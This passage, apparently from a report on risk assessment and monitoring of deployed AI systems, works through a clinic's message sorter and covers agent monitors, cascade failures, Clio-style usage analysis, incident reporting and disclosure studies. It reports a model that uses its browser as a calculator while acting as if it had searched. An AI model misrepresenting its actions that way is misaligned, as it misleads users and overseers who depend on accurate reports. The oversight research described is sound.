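Developers have started to monitor whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's reasoning and tool use together and can stop the task. The company estimated that monitoring its internal work takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work itself. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These monitors would probably help when an agent is breaking into a network. They would be much less likely to flag the reminder to the shared phone,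 because nothing in the agent's instructions or actions shows who reads the messages.

Neumann and Singh propose that assessors also study the "cascade", or how effects build up as data passes between components and companies. A component might add information, change the model's behaviour, adapt it to a user, block some content or rearrange the answer. Suppose a privacy filter removes names from the clinic's notes before the model summarises them. A patient's notes say "Tom is allergic to penicillin", where Tom is the patient's brother. The filter changes this to "[name] is allergic to penicillin", and the summary attributes the allergy to the patient. The filter and the model could each pass their own tests, as could the parts of the workplace chatbot described earlier.

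Usually nobody can see the whole chain, because each company sees only the part it manages. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't solve this, since the software around the model can remain secret. Testing the finished product reveals the wrong allergy but not its cause, so the clinic might complain to the model's developer when the filter is at fault. Neumann and Singh therefore want studies of cascades to complement tests of models. They argue mainly from illustrations and don't measure how often such failures happen.

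A clinic can apply the idea without access to the products' code. It can create a record for a fictional patient who shares a phone, needs an interpreter and has a brother with an allergy, then follow that record through every product until it reaches a doctor, a receptionist or a text message. At each handover, someone compares what arrived with what the previous product received. If a product has attributed the brother's allergy to the patient, the clinic knows which supplier to call. The clinic should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a component or gives an agent a new tool, because the old result no longer describes the system in use.

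## Deciding on release and checking the map against actual use

The clinic now knows enough to decide whether to use its message sorter. In the earlier example, where 30% of messages come from patients writing in a second language, the clinic would lose about 416 urgent messages a year if nobody checked the sorter's work. If a nurse reads every message and catches 95% of the sorter's misses, the loss falls to about 21. If the clinic had decided in advance to accept no more than 25 a year, the sorter would pass only with the nurse checking its work.

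### From the map to a decision

Refusing is the safest choice when a harm could be severe and permanent, or when nobody can fill in an important part of the map. But refusing has a downside too. Suppose the receptionists currently read messages in order of arrival and overlook 60 urgent ones a year. If the clinic refuses to use the sorter and the nurse together, it will overlook 39 more urgent messages a year than it would with them. The assessor should therefore estimate the harm from the current arrangement as carefully as the harm from the new one.

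Narrowing the purpose keeps most of the benefit when the danger comes from one part of the use. The clinic could let the sorter decide only the order in which the nurse reads messages. She would then read every message, and a mistake would delay a patient by hours instead of days. Partial restrictions still need to be checked against the numbers, though. If the nurse read only the second-language messages, she would do 30% of the reading, but the clinic would still miss about 166 urgent messages a year.

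Restricting access suits harms that depend on who is using the system. OpenAI did this when it limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security work to a small group of testers. The provider can keep the product's full capabilities and knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. The drawbacks are that honest people outside the group can't use a helpful tool, and that attackers can steal an approved customer's login.

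A company that releases in stages starts with a few users and adds more if the results are good. How much it learns depends on the size of each stage. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a stage of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a case, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the same fault would appear 1,000 times daily. Early users may also be unusually keen or skilled, so the company should include some ordinary users before it relies on the results.

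Releasing with monitoring makes sense if the harm builds up slowly and somebody can both see it and stop it. xAI needed little monitoring to learn about the Grok pictures, because they were public, but it took until mid-January to announce that it would stop them. A monitoring plan should therefore specify a threshold, a person and an action. For example, a medical practice could write, "If we find two urgent messages in the routine folder in one week, the practice manager switches the sorter off that day."

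### What should reopen the assessment

Any decision to release rests on the setting in the map, so a change in that setting should reopen the assessment. For the clinic, the most likely changes are these:

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New users, such as temporary doctors | Everyone knows the sorter's limits | The lists of users and misuses |
| A new tool, such as automatic booking | A person acts on every result | The routes from an error to a harm |
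| A new market, such as a second clinic | The miss rate and the mix of languages | The test on local messages |
| A new model version | Every test result | All the tests |
| A lost check, such as the nurse's retirement | The 95% catch rate | The decision itself |

To catch an unannounced new model version, the clinic can keep 100 old messages with known answers and run them through the sorter every month. If the results shift, the clinic can ask the supplier what changed.

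Reviewing the model only at each new version would still miss a lot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. New models mattered more for the kinds whose rates changed most. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during this period, which may explain some of the variation. Other possible causes include world events, the season, and new tools or applications that people connect to the model.

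The clinic can catch gradual changes by setting limits on the number of times the nurse corrects the sorter each month, which it already records. At the estimated rates, that number would be about 33, and chance alone would rarely take it above 50 or below 15. More than 50 corrections suggests that the sorter has got worse or the patients have changed. Fewer than 15 might be good news, but it might also mean that the nurse has stopped reading carefully.

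### Watching use without reading conversations

A company that hosts a chatbot could learn how people use it by reading their conversations, but there are far too many, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to get around both problems. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group. Staff see only the groups, after a final check removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

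The tool sorted 94% of 19,476 invented conversations into the right categories, and analysing 100,000 real ones cost about $49. Its main advantage is that staff don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anyone reading just one of those conversations might have seen only ordinary marketing copy. Anthropic also used the tool during launches and before major world events, when unexpected uses seemed more likely.

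In spring 2026, three outside research groups ran their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. An assessor relying on that research would have listed the right uses but badly underestimated how consequential they were.

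The method's privacy rules make its errors hard to catch. Claude answers a researcher's question about each conversation, and the researcher sees only categories and percentages. If the question is badly worded, Claude may misclassify thousands of conversations, and nobody can read them to check. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which is less casual.

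Anthropic notes in its appendix that the pilot also left out business customers, including companies that build products on Claude. A clinic's supplier would normally be one of these companies. Such studies can therefore show how the public uses a chatbot but miss every hospital, bank and school that uses the same model through another company's product.

Microsoft's researchers automatically removed identifying details from Copilot conversations and reported only totals covering more than 200 users, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Anthropic's tool on invented medical chats and showed in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that layered protections of this sort can still leak private information. *Urania* (2025) presents an alternative with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

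Companies also learn little from logs about why people do things. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a British survey, about a quarter of the sample reported jailbreaking. Their reasons included entertainment, finding out what the chatbot couldn't do, and looking for information. A company that counted every jailbreak as an attack would greatly overestimate the number of attackers, so it is worth surveying users as well as reading logs.

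### Abuse reports, audits and incident reports

Automatic monitoring misses many problems that people notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A provider therefore needs an easy way for people to report abuse, and it should be open to people without an account. The women in the Grok pictures, for example, needed a way to complain whether or not they used Grok.

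An audit can find harms that nobody has reported, but its success depends heavily on which cases it examines. If a doctor at the clinic rereads 200 randomly chosen messages that the sorter and the nurse both treated as routine, she has only about a 1% chance of finding even one lost urgent message, because they are so rare. She would do better to list patients who went to hospital within a week of writing and check what happened to their messages.

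Laws on incident reporting mainly cover serious harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law requires the reports to be public, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses.

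That is a large omission, because in a year the nurse would correct about 395 of the sorter's mistakes and miss about 21. The clinic would have about 19 near misses to learn from for every lost message, and most of them would come before anybody was hurt. Aviation has collected near-miss reports for decades.

A report also has to help people find the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping logs of what the agent did, documents describing the system, and information about the tools it used. For the agent that sent a reminder about a sexual health appointment to a shared phone, the log would show whether it had seen a note about the phone. If it had, the problem is how it handled the note. If the note was in a database the agent couldn't open, the clinic has to fix the connection. Public databases rarely contain such details,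 because companies submit them voluntarily, if at all.

### The gaps that NIST found

NIST held three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants in total, and reviewed 87 papers to find out what makes monitoring hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results and divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, whether it resists attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society.

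Several of the gaps bear directly on the risk map:

- Companies have no trusted standards for what to monitor or how, and often no agreed baseline to compare results with.
- They share little information about incidents, partly because they have few incentives to do so.
- Providers often don't know whether their users are doctors, children or elderly people, although this changes the stakes.
- Employers can't see which AI services their staff use on personal accounts.
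- Many organisations don't check whether customers break the terms of service, for instance by retraining a model to make sexual images of children.
- Incident records capture harm to one person better than harm spread across thousands.

Participants talked about how people interact with AI proportionally more than the published papers did, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues suggest that human interaction with AI may be underexplored. Their report collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common each problem is or test any remedy. It also leaves open who should do the monitoring, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Official answers will take a while, so an organisation should write its own triggers and record why it chose them.

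### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up central control of the model. One workshop participant told NIST that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

Companies that rent out computers to run open models can still watch for abuse on their own services. The developer can count downloads, look at modified versions that people publish and invite reports of harm. But these measures don't show what a criminal does with a private copy, except perhaps through a victim's complaint that doesn't name the model.

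Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't rely on monitoring as a condition of release. Narrowing the model's purpose also has little effect, because a licence that forbids a use doesn't stop anyone from trying it. The developer can still release in stages, by hosting the model first and publishing the weights months later. Hosting gives it evidence about ordinary use and common attacks, but weaker evidence about what people will do after they remove the safeguards. Open weights also have benefits, such as letting a hospital run the model without sending patients' data to anybody and letting outside researchers examine it. The developer has to weigh those benefits against the worst plausible misuse before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

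### Did companies disclose the risks that later caused harm?

Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used this rule to compare what companies had disclosed with what later went wrong. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

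Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings before and after the event. For each one, the researchers asked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself:

| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

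In half of the incidents, the company didn't disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. When a company hadn't disclosed the risk beforehand, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases (99 of 1,049). Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as car crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after.

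These figures do not measure foresight. A company may foresee a harm but not disclose it because it is unlikely to cost investors much. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of the 150 incidents in which its AI systems caused harm, perhaps because a single incident hardly matters to a company of its size. A company can also be credited with disclosing a harm it did not foresee, if its warning is broad enough. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of a later case in which its chatbot made things up, though it would have matched almost any incident.

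The timing also suggests that companies were responding more to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than to their own incidents. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as many companies began listing AI risks at about the same time. When a company started to disclose a type of risk, it had suffered an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6% of cases. When companies changed a product after an incident, as Cruise did by recalling the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars, they were responding to regulators, courts or the press.

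The comparison leaves out most deliberate misuse. The researchers classed 43% of all 9,001 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones. In many cases, such as a voice-cloning scam, nobody knows which company's AI the criminal used. OpenAI is missing too, because it doesn't file with the regulator. The databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

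### What incident counts leave out

The databases rely mostly on news reports, which cover only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events described in English. The 43% is therefore a share of reported incidents, and the true share of misuse could be higher or lower. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 15% of language-model failures to intentional abuse.

Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the count can rise because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or each use has become more dangerous. They recommend estimating harm and use separately. If harm doubles while use triples, more people are getting hurt, but harm per use has fallen by a third and the safeguards may be improving. If harm quadruples while use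 triples, harm per use has risen by a third, and somebody should investigate urgently.

One database entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm by an American user, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025. Counting entries would show a sixfold rise, but the number of recorded conversations grew at least 5,000-fold, partly because of what organisations chose to publish in 2025.

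### Scoring an assessor's foresight

Predictions can be scored fairly only if someone wrote them down before the results were known. In an OpenAI study, for example, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways and used those rates to forecast the rates in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts and the scoring rules before looking at the real rates, though the model was already in service by then.

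Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it scored 92%, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But on GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

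The researchers published the simple comparison and the worst error, so readers can judge how far to trust the next forecast. But their method can't predict new kinds of use, because it replays what people asked the previous model. For example, if a chatbot is updated to read images and patients start sending it photographs of rashes, the old conversations won't include any such photographs.

To score predictions about people, the clinic can give each a probability and a deadline. The figures below are invented. The score is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better:

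| Prediction for the first six months | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists copy summaries into sick notes | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A doctor uses the software on children's notes | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Doctors ask it about drug interactions | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A clerk looks up somebody he knows | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A gang copies the patients' records | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

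The average, known as a Brier score, is about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25, so the assessor had some ability to predict how the summaries would be used. The prediction about drug interactions was a false alarm. The score leaves out unintended uses that nobody predicted, so the clinic has to count those separately. If the practice manager also used the summaries to decide who got longer appointments, and nobody had listed this, the assessor foresaw two of the three unintended uses that occurred.

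Assessors can easily improve such a score without improving their foresight. If this one added 95 far-fetched misuses at 1% each and none happened, the average would fall to about 0.007, roughly twenty times better. The clinic should therefore fix the number of predictions in advance, or score only the ten the assessor considered most important.

Safeguards complicate the scoring too. If the supplier blocks children's notes because of the prediction, the predicted use can't happen, and a good warning will look like a false alarm. The prediction should therefore be about attempts, which the block can record. The clinic also needs to say how it will look for each use, because "no" in the table may only mean that nobody checked. A single clinic can't test a 5% prediction, but 200 similar clinics could, since about ten should suffer the attack if the prediction is right.

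Hindsight, which skewed people's judgements in the flood experiment described earlier, is the hardest problem. To judge a missed use fairly, the clinic could give colleagues from another practice the original map and a list of ten possible uses, the one that occurred and nine plausible invented ones. If most of them rank the real use among the most likely, the assessor should have listed it. If they do no better than chance, the assessor probably had no good way to predict it, and the clinic would gain more from faster monitoring than from a longer list.
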